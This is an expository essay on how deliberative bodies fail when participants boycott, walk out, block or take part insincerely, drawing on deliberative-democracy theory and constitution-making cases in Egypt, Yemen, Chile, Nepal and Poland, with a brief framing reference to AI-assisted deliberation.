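# How Collective Deliberation Fails When Some Participants Reject It, and What This Means for AI-Assisted Deliberation

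## What deliberation asks of participants and how they refuse it

Deliberation is a way of settling a common question in which participants exchange reasons and are open to being persuaded by them. Juries deliberate, and parliaments and tenants' meetings sometimes do. Deliberative democracy, the political theory that grew out of this practice, holds that citizens and their representatives owe one another a justification for the laws they impose. Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), trace the idea to Athens in the fifth century BC and note that it long remained aristocratic. Edmund Burke defended deliberation as the business of a parliament of trustees, and John Stuart Mill wanted the better educated to lead it. John Dewey and others joined it firmly to democracy only in the early twentieth century, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) did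 more than anyone to revive it after that.

People can settle a question by reasoning only if they all accept that reasons should settle it, and in most real groups somebody does not. Writers of constitutions have long faced this problem. It also affects AI systems that draft statements for divided groups, and the proposal for a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out what it values before taking irreversible steps.

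### A small example

Nine households own a building together and have money for one repair this year. Five arrive at the meeting wanting a new boiler and four wanting a new roof. The top-floor family passes round photographs of damp spreading along a beam. Someone else reads out an engineer's estimate that the boiler will last another three or four years. Two people who wanted the boiler say they have changed their minds because of the beam. A third says she has followed the arguments and still thinks it matters more that her flat is cold and her sick father is living in it. They vote six to three for the roof, and all nine households pay.

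The two who switched were *updating*, or changing a position in response to reasons. The three who voted against the roof were *holdouts*, people who withheld agreement when most of the others had agreed. Nobody in this meeting was a *refuser*, a person taking part (or entitled to) who does not accept the exchange of reasons as a way to settle the matter.

### What the theorists require

Habermas stated his conditions as the rules of an "ideal speech situation". Under these rules, as listed in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* (Hammond, 2025), anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Coercion may not keep a speaker from using these rights. The rules mostly protect speakers, and Habermas's demands on speakers come from his theory of language. Whoever asserts something claims, usually implicitly, that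 it is true, that it is right by norms the hearers share, and that the speaker means it. A hearer may challenge any of these claims, and the speaker must then have reasons to give.

Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who describes an association of equals who share a commitment to resolving problems of collective choice through public reasoning. They have to share that commitment before the argument starts, and evidence such as a photograph of a beam will not create it in a household that lacks it.

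Gutmann and Thompson set stricter standards for the reasons participants give. Those reasons should appeal to principles that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. The people addressed must also be able to understand them, which rules out appeals to revelation alone. The process must end in a decision that binds everyone for a time but can be challenged later.

All of this presupposes that participants can be persuaded. James Madison described this openness when he explained why the Federal Convention of 1787, which wrote the United States Constitution, met in secret. Madison said that delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to be consistent, whereas behind closed doors each man stayed "open to the force of argument". Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, cites the remark and adds that secrecy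 also makes it easier to drop the public interest and haggle. Publicity suppresses the haggling but encourages grandstanding.

Theorists disagree about how much sincerity matters. For Habermas, a speaker who does not mean what she says violates one of the claims on which communication depends. Gutmann and Thompson are less strict. In the American debate before the 2003 Iraq war, each side suspected that the other's reasons were partisan rationalizations. Gutmann and Thompson argue that the motives mattered less than the fact that both sides acted as if they owed their fellow citizens a justification. Because the government had given its reasons, critics could hold it to them after the invasion.

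Some critics find the conditions too narrow. Hammond reports Iris Marion Young's complaint that norms of good argument favour the speech of the already privileged, and Chantal Mouffe's that these norms rest on the assumption that reason could dissolve political conflict. Hammond replies that Habermas never meant the ideal speech situation as a procedure to put into practice. If the critics are even partly right, some refusals will be justified, and separate tests are needed to identify them.

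### Arguing, bargaining and voting

Elster's *Rationalité et sciences sociales*, a summary of lectures at the Collège de France, identifies arguing, voting and bargaining as the three elementary forms of collective decision. Real decision-making bodies mix them, but each form works differently.

Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, distinguishes arguing, in which people offer reasons and claim that these are valid, from bargaining, in which they exchange threats and promises and claim that these are credible. An owner who says the beam is rotting is arguing. If he says he will stop paying his share unless the roof is chosen, he is bargaining, and his neighbours have to judge whether he would do it. They cannot bargain over the state of the beam. A Czech case from 1992 shows what credibility means in practice. The Czech parliament put a second chamber into its new constitution,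 and many observers took this as an offer of Senate seats to Czech members of the federal assembly if they voted to abolish the federation. They did so, but Elster notes in his 1995 essay that three years after the constitution, nobody had scheduled the Senate elections.

Bargaining can be hard to tell from argument, because bargainers present threats as warnings and interests as principles. In Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". He said that he did not mean to alarm anyone and that this was only a natural consequence.

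*The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) contrasts theories that add up people's preferences, taking them as fixed, with the Habermasian view that public discussion should change those preferences first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas opposed "decisionism" from his early work onward. This was his name for the assumption that political values are brute facts that no argument could alter. The Abbé Sieyès had made a similar point in the French assembly of 1789. He thought it absurd for people to form opinions alone at home, vote, find no majority and go home to think alone again.

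But discussion has to end, and people will usually still disagree when it does. Elster concludes that deliberation can supplement voting but never replace it, so every deliberating group also needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many individual opinions into one result. Gutmann and Thompson also allow bargaining, provided someone justifies its use at some point in a deliberative process.

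### Two kinds of deliberating body

Most of the evidence on refusal comes from two sorts of institution. One is the *constituent assembly*, or constitutional convention, which meets to write or replace a constitution. Elster counts at least seven waves of constitution-making since the late eighteenth century and finds that crises almost always set them off. Delegates in a crisis often have soldiers, crowds or foreign allies to call on, so they can threaten as well as argue. In 1787 states threatened to leave the Union over slavery and over representation in the Senate, and only the threat over slavery worked.

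A *mini-public* is a small body of residents, usually chosen by lot, who meet for a limited time to discuss a public question. Citizens' assemblies, which hear evidence and make recommendations, are the best-known kind. Organizers balance the draw so that members resemble the population, supply information, and hire facilitators to keep the discussion fair. Members seldom have power outside the meetings, and other people decide what to do with their advice, so refusal tends to be less conspicuous than in a constituent assembly.

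### Six forms of refusal

The building with the leaking roof will serve to illustrate them.

1. Not entering: a household that wants no repair at all stays away from the meeting and later denies that the vote binds it.
2. Walking out: the boiler party leaves the room when it sees the count turning.
3. Blocking from inside: an owner raises points of order until the caretaker locks up for the night.
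4. Taking over or dissolving the body: the owner who holds the bank card announces that there will be no more meetings and that he runs the building now.
5. Taking part insincerely: an owner who plans to sell in spring speaks movingly about the beam, because buyers look at roofs.
6. Taking part sincerely but never updating: an owner answers every point honestly, having promised her late husband that she would vote for the boiler whatever anyone said.

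People stay out of deliberation or leave it when they lose little by doing so. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Cohen makes this point about the powerful. He argues that firms that can move their investment elsewhere at little cost are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning with workers about labour standards unless something prevents them from leaving.

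Insincere participation is the hardest form of refusal to detect. According to an old argument, it corrects itself, because speakers who must talk in public about the common good may come to care about it, much as Pascal thought that going through the motions of faith would lead to faith. Elster has some sympathy with this argument but notes how easily people settle on whichever theory of the common good benefits them. He also rejects the cynical conclusion that all talk of the public interest is insincere, since people would gain nothing by pretending to care about the public interest if nobody ever did.

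Delegates who arrived with their votes already fixed are historical examples of the last form. Delaware's delegates came to Philadelphia with instructions, which they had requested themselves, to insist on an equal vote for every state. Many French delegates in 1789 carried similar mandates, but their assembly decided to disregard them, reasoning that a delegate who is not allowed to change his mind cannot deliberate.

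A participant who listens and still holds firm has not refused to deliberate, though from outside a considered vote looks exactly like a fixed one. The daughter with the sick father considered the beam and decided the other way, whereas the widow had nothing to consider because of her promise. Gutmann and Thompson do not expect deliberation to usually produce agreement. Elster would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it, since unanimity may only show that people followed the crowd.

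Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, built this point into a measurement. In 19 deliberative forums, they had each participant sort some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and surveyed preferences among the possible actions. Then, for every pair of participants, they compared how much the two agreed on the statements with how much they agreed on the actions. Two people who differ widely on the risks of nuclear power and about as widely on whether to build it score well, since their disagreement makes sense in terms both can follow. The researchers did not use change of opinion as the mark of quality, because groups can also shift by talking themselves into extremes. Scores rose in the vast majority of the forums, most of all where the organizers had first spent time building the group. However, the index describes a relation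 among people, so it would not pick out the widow.

A majority can also refuse to deliberate, and it has less need of walkouts because it can stop listening and call the vote. In Spain in 1931, a small majority wrote leftist and secular principles into the constitution without regard for its opponents' views. In Bulgaria in 1990–91, ethnic Bulgarians controlled the process and adopted some of the most illiberal provisions in the new constitutions of Eastern Europe, at the expense of the Turkish-speaking Muslim minority. Elster, who gives both examples, also describes a counterexample. After the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's Civic Forum could have swept the elections to the constituent assembly under a majority system, but it chose proportional representation because it wanted every political tendency represented, including the Communists.

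### Four kinds of failure

The six forms describe what refusers do, not what happens to the group. Any one form can lead to more than one result.

The group may reach *no decision*. The meeting breaks up or time runs out, and the status quo continues, which benefits anyone who prefers it. This is not always a disaster. Israel's founders could not agree after 1948 on whether to have a constitution, and from 1950 the Knesset passed a series of basic laws instead. Honest disagreement can produce the same deadlock as refusal, so a deadlock alone does not prove who caused it.

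Or the group may reach *a decision that the people it binds reject*, as when the household that stayed away does not pay for the roof. Even people who took part and agreed may not act on the decision. Habermas (1998) concedes that consensus reached in discussion does not lead directly to action, because seeing that something is right is a weak motive for doing it. Gutmann and Thompson's answer is to keep decisions open to revision, since the losers are more likely to accept a result they have some chance of reversing.

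*A decision distorted by the refusers* can look like a success because the group decides and people comply, but reasons would have produced a different outcome. In the French assembly of 1789, radical members insisted on voting by roll call, and lists of those who had opposed them circulated in Paris. Frightened delegates spoke and voted against their convictions, and Elster thinks this fear contributed greatly to the defeat of proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Distortion can also occur without threats. Elster warns that a little discussion can be worse than none if it leads some people, but not all, to align themselves with the common good. Suppose six of the nine households stop pressing their private claims while three continue. Those three may now do better than if everyone had haggled from the start. Distortion is the hardest failure to establish because one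 has to say what the group would otherwise have decided.

Finally, there is *the end of the body itself*, after which it cannot decide this question or any later one. Soldiers may close it, a rival may absorb it, or its members may vote it out of existence, as those of the Czechoslovak federal assembly did. The dispute over the federation had crowded out every other issue on which the two sides might have traded concessions, and Elster suggests that separation, the second choice of both, was arguably the only compromise left.

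## Boycotts and walkouts in constitution-making

About 20 large attempts at constitutional reform are under way worldwide in any given year, and few of them finish. In *How Constitution-Making Fails and What We Can Learn from It*, a paper for the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, Zulueta-Fülscher (2023) counts only eight that produced a new or fundamentally amended constitution from 2018 to 2023. These two figures don't give a success rate, since many attempts last several years. All eight, including those in Cuba, Chad and Algeria, were unilateral, meaning that one side could settle the text without having to negotiate an agreement with its opponents.

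Zulueta-Fülscher calls a process a failure if it misses its stated aim of producing a new or revised constitution by the agreed date, and sorts failures into five types. Some processes produce a draft and then stop for good, as Yemen's did. Some fail and restart fairly soon, as in Kenya and in Nepal, whose first assembly failed to agree despite several extensions. Others pause for years, as in Myanmar, where the military rulers suspended their National Convention in 1996 and recalled it in 2004. In a partial failure, the text leaves out some of the agreed reforms or alters them. The last type is an amendment with no realistic chance of passing. Myanmar's 2008 constitution, which the military had written, could not be changed without the votes of military representatives. Because the test for failure is procedural, Egypt's 2012 constitution does not count as one, although the army suspended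 it about half a year later.

### What happens when one side leaves

Like-minded people agree more easily when their opponents are absent, whether by choice or because they were never invited. Zulueta-Fülscher, following the political scientist Donald Horowitz, adds that such agreements are less durable. Simple arithmetic explains why agreement is easier. Suppose that the views of 100 delegates are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100 and that they decide by simple majority. Any proposal then needs the support of somebody near 50. If the 30 delegates at the top of the scale walk out, the deciding vote belongs to somebody near 35, and the text will move that way even though neither the delegates nor the voters who must live under it have changed their minds.

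A walkout can stop the work or leave the other side in control of it, depending on the decision rule. If decisions need two-thirds of all 100 members, 34 members can block everything by staying away. If the rule counts only those present, the same 34 lose their veto by leaving, because the remaining 66 need only 44 votes. They also lose it if the body can fill their seats with substitutes.

Losers who have left the process can campaign against the text, ignore it or fight it. In Kenya they campaigned. A broad and participatory National Constitutional Conference adopted a draft in March 2004 with an essentially parliamentary system and strong devolution. President Kibaki's coalition disliked the draft and used a simple majority in parliament to restore a very powerful presidency, against the wishes of the opposition parties and civil society. The dispute produced a new political force, the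 Orange Democratic Movement, and 57 per cent of voters rejected the amended draft in the 2005 referendum. In Libya the warring parties ignored the text. Voters had elected a drafting assembly in 2014, made up mostly of independents with loose ties to the main political groups. It adopted a draft in July 2017, while rival governments and their militias competed for control of the country. According to Zulueta-Fülscher, the draft met none of the warring parties' demands.

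### Egypt, 2012–13

After the overthrow of Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, a council of generals governed Egypt under a constitutional declaration it had issued itself. Islamists won the first parliamentary elections, with the Muslim Brotherhood and the more conservative Salafis taking about 70 per cent of the seats. Parliament had to choose a constituent assembly of 100 members. The first assembly lasted only weeks. Its non-Islamist members resigned one after another in early April 2012, alleging that Islamists dominated it, and the courts disbanded it soon afterwards.

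On 7 June the parties agreed to divide a second assembly equally between Islamists and non-Islamists. The agreement broke down within days because they had not settled who counted as an Islamist, according to Ottaway's *Egypt* (2012), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. The Brotherhood wanted to count only members of its own Freedom and Justice Party and of the Salafi Al-Nour Party. Its opponents also counted the moderate al-Wasat Party, several smaller groups and even al-Azhar, the country's main Islamic university. Under the Brotherhood's definition, a delegate from al-Azhar would fill a non-Islamist seat. When parliament approved the assembly's members on 12 June, 57 legislators walked out. A Constitutional Court judge immediately resigned from the assembly, saying he did not want to draw the court into political fights, and the generals withdrew their representative the next day.

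None of this could stop the assembly. Its members were supposed to seek consensus on each article, but if they couldn't reach it, the article could pass with 67 votes, or with 57 in a second vote two days later. More members left in the autumn, including the representatives of the Coptic Church. The assembly filled some of the empty seats with substitutes, and at the end of November it passed more than 230 articles in one overnight session with very little dissent.

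The December referendum approved the constitution by about 64 per cent to 36, but only around a third of the electorate voted, and large parts of the opposition boycotted it. In June 2013 protests against the Brotherhood's government spread across the country. The army removed President Mohamed Morsi and immediately suspended the constitution. A substantially amended version, sponsored by the armed forces, followed in January 2014.

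The constitution's fall had causes beyond the walkout. Ottaway, writing the day after it, thought that some non-Islamist parties wanted the assembly to fail, because the generals were threatening to rewrite the constitution themselves or revive the one of 1971. Either would have given Islamists less influence than an elected body would. A case before the Constitutional Court might also lead to parliament's dissolution, which was another reason to delay. (The court dissolved the lower house that same week, though the assembly carried on.) Like Cohen's mobile firms, the politicians who walked out had somewhere else to go and lost little by leaving. On this reading, the walkout was an early move in a struggle for power that would have continued whatever the text said. The protesters of June 2013 were calling for Morsi to go, and few objected to particular articles.

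The boycott still mattered because it left half the political class with no reason to defend the constitution when the army moved against it. But what happened next does not fit Horowitz's rule well. The Brotherhood had no part in writing the 2014 constitution either, yet that constitution has lasted many times longer than its predecessor. An army willing to enforce a constitution can make up for much of the lack of agreement behind it.

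### Yemen, 2013–15

The Houthis, an armed movement from Yemen's far north, had fought six rounds of war against the government before 2011. They nevertheless joined the National Dialogue Conference, which opened in March 2013 after a popular uprising had forced out President Ali Abdullah Saleh. They had 35 of its 565 seats, while Saleh's old ruling party had 112 and the southern separatist movement had 85. The organizers also reserved places for women, young people and civil society. A proposal needed the support of 90 per cent of the delegates voting. If it fell short, a committee looked for a compromise, which then needed 75 per cent. The Houthis therefore could not block a decision alone, though few such bodies have required such large majorities.

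When the conference ended in January 2014, delegates had agreed that Yemen should become a federation but not on how many regions it should have. By then gunmen had murdered two Houthi delegates, the second on his way to one of the closing sessions, and the Houthis had walked out of that session. President Abd Rabbu Mansur Hadi asked a small committee to decide on the regions, and in February it settled on six. The Houthis rejected the map, which placed their home province in a highland region with no coast and few resources.

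Houthi fighters seized Sanaa in September 2014, with help from troops loyal to Saleh and momentum from protests against a rise in fuel prices. The draft constitution, which contained the six regions, reached President Hadi more than three months later, on 3 January 2015. In mid-January the Houthis abducted his chief of staff on his way to a meeting about the draft. They then surrounded the presidential palace, and Hadi resigned within days. The draft was never adopted. Zulueta-Fülscher describes the capture of the capital and the start of the civil war as responses to the draft, but the Houthis already held the city, and the draft set off only the last step of their takeover.

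The text cannot have caused the seizure of Sanaa, since there was no text yet, although the map had been public since February. The older conflict explains more of the failure. The Houthis had weapons, a grievance over fuel prices that many other Yemenis shared, and a new ally in the former president they had fought for years. Zulueta-Fülscher lists Yemen among the countries where a long war kept producing new parties and changing old ones, which makes any bargain among them hard to keep. The text's content still mattered in the final stage, because the abduction targeted one provision just as it was about to move forward.

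Even so, the conference was not a fair test of inclusion, because after ten inclusive months it left the most divisive question to a small committee that the president controlled. Perhaps the Houthis would have fought over any map that someone else drew. It is hard to know whether they would have accepted one they had helped to draw, because nobody offered them one.

### Chile's two drafts

The right took its seats in Chile's Constitutional Convention and no party walked out, but the majority did not need the right's votes.

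General Pinochet's junta imposed Chile's constitution in 1980, and later governments amended it many times. In October 2019 a small rise in metro fares set off protests and riots across the country, and within a month most of the parties in Congress had agreed to let voters decide whether to replace it. A year later 78 per cent voted to do so. The left and independents dominated the convention elected in 2021. Voters rejected its draft in a referendum in September 2022, and a second body, the Constitutional Council, tried again in 2023 with the right in control.

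| | Convention, 2021–22 | Council, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total seats | 155 | 51 |
| Seats held by the right | 37 | 34 |
| Votes needed to pass a provision | 104 (two-thirds) | 31 (three-fifths) |
| Votes needed to block one | 52 | 21 |
| Referendum vote against the draft | 61.9% | 55.8% |
| Referendum turnout | 86% | 84% |

The two-thirds rule in Chile's constitutional convention was meant to force the left and right to agree. *It's the procedures, stupid* (Ginsburg and Álvarez, 2023) recounts that the left objected to the rule during the 2019 negotiations because it would let the right easily strike down whatever it disliked. The right then won only 24 per cent of the seats, 15 seats short of a veto. *How not to write a constitution* (Larrain, Negretto and Voigt, 2023) attributes this result to unusual circumstances. Voting was voluntary, and only 41.5 per cent of the electorate took part,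 probably those keenest on change. The right-wing president, Sebastián Piñera, was deeply unpopular, and his allies had no reforms to offer because they had never wanted a new constitution. Six months later, the same parties won 43.9 per cent of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies, about their usual share.

The majority made little effort to correct for this. It did not distribute the convention's offices in proportion to seats, though the right was the largest group in a fragmented body. The Socialists, the strongest party of the traditional centre-left, decided early to negotiate with the parties to their left because together they were more likely to reach two-thirds. The right was also partly to blame. One part of it showed interest in talks with the centre-left, but the other had no intention of bargaining, and any moderate who reached a deal would have lost the hardliners' support.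 Right-wing parties were working for a "no" vote well before the draft was complete.

That draft had 388 provisions. It declared Chile a plurinational state, gave indigenous peoples a degree of separate justice, and included a right to abortion. Average support for approving a new text was 56 per cent in January 2022, before the public knew what the committees were proposing, and fell to 35 per cent by May. The final defeat was rare. Ginsburg and Álvarez cite a count of 179 constitutional plebiscites between 1789 and 2016, of which only 6 per cent ended in the rejection of a newly drafted constitution.

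Larrain and colleagues argue that excluding the right produced a text well to the left of the electorate and turned right-wing parties into early opponents. Voters may instead have rejected the draft because they disliked its content. Dissent's *The Referendum in Chile* reports a survey in which people who had voted against the draft most often mentioned plurinationality and a low opinion of the convention's members.

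People's stated reasons can be rationalizations, though, so Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez used an experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*. During the campaign, they showed Chileans four pairs of imaginary constitutions and asked which of each pair they preferred. The constitutions varied at random on four issues: whether Chile was one nation or several, the form of the legislature, the state's role in pensions, and the balance between property rights and environmental protection. Constitutions that made Chile plurinational did not lose badly, which suggests that plurinationality had not caused the real draft's defeat. Left-wing supporters of that draft preferred versions that resembled it, and everyone else was largely indifferent. The vote itself depended more than the researchers had expected on the unpopularity of President Gabriel Boric's new government, dislike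 of how the convention had worked, and signals from political parties.

These results weaken the simple explanation that voters rejected the draft because of its content, but they do not rule it out, since abortion was not among the four issues that varied. They are also consistent with the explanation that excluding the right contributed to the defeat. If right-wing parties had helped shape the draft, they would have had less reason to signal "no" to their voters, and people also disliked how the convention conducted itself. There is some evidence that hostile signals were especially effective. In an August 2022 survey experiment with 1,204 Chileans, described by the political science site Good Authority, calling the draft extreme and divisive raised opposition to it, while calling it reasonable and consensual did not raise support.

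Ginsburg and Álvarez put most of the blame on procedure. Committees passed proposals by simple majority, which encouraged them to send the full convention radical ideas that could never win two-thirds there. Larrain and colleagues cite a committee that voted 13 to 12 for a single-chamber legislature, a proposal that had no chance of passing but polarized the debate from the start. The final draft replaced the Senate with a different second chamber. The convention adopted provisions one at a time and never voted on the whole text, because delegates feared that a final vote would serve as a veto. Flawed procedure is a serious alternative to exclusion as an explanation, but the two overlap here, because a final two-thirds vote was the one point at which dissatisfied moderates could have joined the right and demanded changes.

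For the second attempt, the parties in Congress tried to correct these mistakes. They appointed 24 experts to write a first draft and allowed independents to run for the council only on party lists. Voters then reversed the earlier balance between left and right. José Antonio Kast's Republican Party, which was to the right of the traditional right and opposed replacing the constitution, won 23 seats. The traditional right won 11, and the left won 16, too few to block anything. Noema's *Lessons From Chile* describes how the council reworked the experts' draft to suit its agenda. The left campaigned against the result, and in December 2023 voters rejected this draft too.

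The two referendums come close to a controlled comparison, and together they cast doubt on several explanations that fit the first one. Left-wing content cannot explain both rejections. Boric's government was still unpopular in December 2023, so if Chileans had only been passing judgment on it, a draft written by his opponents should have done well. The difference between voluntary and compulsory voting, which Larrain and colleagues stress, was also absent the second time, because voting was compulsory both for the council and for the referendum on its text. In both cases, a majority had the power to write the draft without the other side and used it.

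But politicians ran both processes. Hilbink (2024) argues that the division between the public and the political elite in Chile mattered more than polarization within the public. About a fifth of the ballots in the council election were blank or spoiled, which is consistent with that view. Couso (2024) thinks it was a mistake to expect polarization to pause because a country had begun to write a constitution. Voters could also be selective, because rejecting a draft left a functioning constitution in place, though 79 per cent still wanted to change it after the 2022 defeat. In *Constituent Assemblies*, Elster, Gargarella and colleagues use the same consideration to explain why most assemblies adopt constitutions by simple majority, since a country with no constitution to fall back on cannot wait for two-thirds to agree.

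### Does including opponents help?

Case studies cannot separate the effects of a withdrawal from those of the conflict that provoked it, because the two nearly always occur together. Several researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many constitutions. *Being There Is Half the Battle* (Eisenstadt and Maboudi 2019) examines 195 new constitutions from the previous 40 years and distinguishes participation from inclusion, which reformers often conflate. Participation is how many people take part, for example by commenting online or attending workshops, while inclusion is how wide a range of organized interests has advocates in the drafting. When the analysis considered both, inclusion was associated with gains in democracy and participation added little. In Egypt, one of the paper's examples, thousands of people commented on the 2012 text through social media while the opposition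 was leaving the assembly. In Iceland, another example, citizen drafters wanted to end the overrepresentation of rural districts in parliament. Voters approved their proposal in a consultative referendum, but a parliament whose majority owed its position to those districts shelved it.

Schnelle (2026) also asked whether governments honour the rights that a new constitution grants. Countries where rivals can write a constitution together differ in many ways from countries where they cannot, so Schnelle used statistical weighting to make the two groups similar on the characteristics for which there were data. Inclusion across party lines still improved the protection of rights in practice, and public participation mattered less than expected. Schnelle thinks inclusion probably helps because inclusive bodies create courts and other institutions that can check the government, which makes it easier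 for citizens to defend the constitution together. Using evidence from 1900 to 2015, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, likewise credit agreement among rival political elites, more than direct popular involvement, with strengthening liberal democracy.

Three studies with different measures and methods point the same way, which makes their shared finding somewhat more credible. But weighting can only adjust for recorded differences, and enemies' willingness to negotiate is hard to record. That willingness may produce both the inclusive assembly and the better democracy afterwards. Hanna Lerner's chapter in the volume by Elster and colleagues offers some support for this explanation. In the six divided societies she studied, including Egypt and Tunisia, the formal process tended to succeed where informal talks had come before it and to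 fail where they had not.

A second limitation is that Eisenstadt and Maboudi's statistics cover only constitutions that came into force, so they cannot show whether inclusion makes adoption more likely. Zulueta-Fülscher's eight unilateral successes suggest that it makes adoption less likely. Both findings can be true, since including opponents may lower the chance of adopting a constitution while improving those that are adopted.

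Inclusion also does not protect a constitution indefinitely. Tunisia's 2014 constitution is one of Eisenstadt and Maboudi's best cases. Islamists and secularists there negotiated it with each other while those in Egypt were failing to do the same. In 2022, President Kais Saied replaced it with his own constitution, which is one of the eight on Zulueta-Fülscher's list.

Zulueta-Fülscher advises including any group that could mobilize citizens for or against the reform. But each additional party whose consent is required can block the reform. Promising seats can also encourage people to form new groups to claim them.

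## Blocking and delay under unanimity rules

When every member of a body has to consent, the chance of agreement falls quickly as the number of members grows. If each of *n* members independently accepts a proposal with probability *p*, the chance that all of them accept is *pⁿ*. With 50 members who are each 95 per cent likely to accept, the chance of unanimity is about 8 per cent, whereas a two-thirds majority is practically certain. For unanimity to have a 50 per cent chance, each member would have to be 98.6 per cent likely to accept. If one member is certain to refuse, the chance is zero.

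Members of real bodies do not decide independently. They hear the same arguments, proposers rewrite the text to meet objections, and few people enjoy being the only one to say no, so agreement is more likely than the formula suggests. But a veto also gives people a reason to refuse things they would otherwise accept. If the nine households with the leaking roof needed unanimous consent for a repair worth 1,000 euros to each of them, one owner could refuse unless the others bought him new windows. As long as the windows cost less than 8,000 euros, the other eight would be better off buying them than going without the repair. Under majority rule they would ignore him. Once he succeeded, a second owner might ask for a balcony, and the combined demands could exceed what the repair is worth, so the repair might fail even though all nine households wanted it.

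### What happens without agreement

A blocker's risk depends on the default, which is what happens if the group agrees on nothing. The owner who wanted windows was bluffing to some extent, because he would also have had to live with the leak. An owner who wants no repair doesn't need to bluff, because he loses nothing by blocking.

The default, meaning what happens if talks fail, also limits what the other members can obtain. Suppose the possible rules for some dangerous activity lie on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 100 (a total ban), and each member prefers whatever is closest to its own ideal. If the default is no rule, a member whose ideal is 10 will accept anything up to 20, because 20 is as far from 10 as 0 is, and will veto anything stricter. Even if every other member wants 80, a unanimous agreement cannot go above 20. A member whose ideal is 0 will veto every rule. If the default is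 instead a total ban, the member whose ideal is 10 will accept 80, even though its preferences have not changed, because blocking 80 would lead to 100.

### The liberum veto

In the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end the session by declaring that he did not allow it to continue. Because deputies treated the laws of a session as a single whole, his objection also voided everything they had already agreed. The Sejm held ordinary sessions only every two years, for six weeks each, so one deputy could delay legislation by two years.

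Deputies had long sought unanimity without much harm, because they expected a minority to give way after enough persuasion. In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a Lithuanian deputy, objected to prolonging the session beyond its six weeks and left. His colleagues disliked this but accepted that it was lawful, and the session ended without result. Others copied him, and by 1688 objectors had broken up a session before it elected its speaker. The historian Jacek Jędruch counted 53 sessions that passed no legislation, out of about 150 held between 1573 and 1763, and attributed 32 of the failures to the veto. Under Augustus III, who reigned for three decades until 1763, only the session of 1736 passed any laws.

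Under the liberum veto, an enemy of Poland could defeat a bill by bribing one deputy, where majority rule would have required bribing half the chamber. Historians have found records of such bribes in the correspondence of foreign envoys. France and Brandenburg paid for disruption in the seventeenth century, and Prussia and Russia did so in the eighteenth. At the session of 1744, a deputy named Wilczewski is said to have told the chamber that Prussian money was circulating among its members, and to have shown them some of the coins. Prussia and Russia also protected the veto by treaty. They agreed in 1764 to preserve the Commonwealth's constitution, and four years later Russia made itself the guarantor of the veto. Both wanted Poland to have low taxes and a small army, and sessions broken up by the veto kept it that way.

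The veto was only one cause of Poland's weakness. Great landowners controlled many of the deputies who used it, and they would have been powerful under any voting rule. By Jędruch's count, 21 of the failed sessions collapsed without a veto. A session could also avoid the veto by organizing as a "confederation", a sworn league of nobles that could decide by majority. One such session abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

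### Obstruction in the House of Commons

The British House of Commons decided by majority, yet in the 1870s a few Irish members found they could block it almost as well as a Polish deputy could block the Sejm. The House had no rule for ending a debate while anyone still wished to speak. Members could also move to adjourn, which opened another debate. Because a bill lapsed if it had not passed by the end of the session, anyone who kept talking could use up the time that other bills needed.

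Joseph Biggar and Charles Stewart Parnell did this systematically from 1877. They wanted self-government for Ireland and saw little reason to help Westminster work smoothly without it. That summer, a group of about seven kept the House sitting for 26 hours over a bill on South Africa. Isaac Butt, who led the Irish party and believed in persuading the English by courteous argument, condemned the tactic. But it made Parnell popular in Ireland, and by 1880 he led the party.

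In January 1881 William Gladstone's government introduced a bill to allow imprisonment without trial in Ireland. Parnell's members resisted it through a sitting of more than 41 hours, until the Speaker, Henry Brand, ended the debate on his own authority and put the question to a vote. No rule allowed him to do this. He had arranged it with Gladstone beforehand, on condition that Gladstone reform the House's procedure. The next day the House suspended 36 Irish members and adopted emergency rules. In 1882 it permanently adopted closure, the power to end debate by a vote, and in 1887 it allowed any member to propose closure, subject to the Speaker's consent.

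The Irish members failed to stop the bill, which became law in March 1881. It is less clear whether obstruction failed, since it had given Parnell control of his party and forced the House to spend its time on Ireland. Closure also harmed members who had never obstructed anything, because it let later governments cut short sincere speeches. Obstruction would have worked just as well against a good bill, though what this bill did makes it easy to sympathize with the obstructors.

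### Nepal's first Constituent Assembly

Nepal's first Constituent Assembly, like the old House of Commons, could put off its decisions, and it did so for four years. It opened on 28 May 2008 with 601 members, abolished the monarchy the same day, and had two years to write a constitution. Under the interim constitution, members were to seek unanimity on each article and fall back on a two-thirds majority if they could not reach it. The Maoists, who had ended a ten-year insurgency in 2006, held about 38 per cent of the seats, enough to block a two-thirds majority alone. Their two main rivals, the Nepali Congress and the Unified Marxist-Leninists, could do the same if they voted together.

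They disagreed most about federalism. The Maoists and many parties representing ethnic minorities and the southern plains wanted provinces that reflected ethnic identity. The Congress and the Marxist-Leninists feared that such provinces would divide the country. *Constitution Making and the Failure of Constituent Assembly* (Bhandari, 2012) describes how the assembly amended the interim constitution ten times and extended its deadline to four years. The parties lost very little by an extension, because the interim constitution stayed in force and they kept their seats and their chance of forming the next government. The Supreme Court then ruled out any more extensions. In the last weeks party leaders agreed on eleven provinces, but the deal collapsed amid protests. At midnight on 27 May 2012 the prime minister, the Maoist Baburam Bhattarai, announced that the assembly was dissolved and blamed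 his two main rivals. The interim constitution did not provide for ending the assembly without a new constitution.

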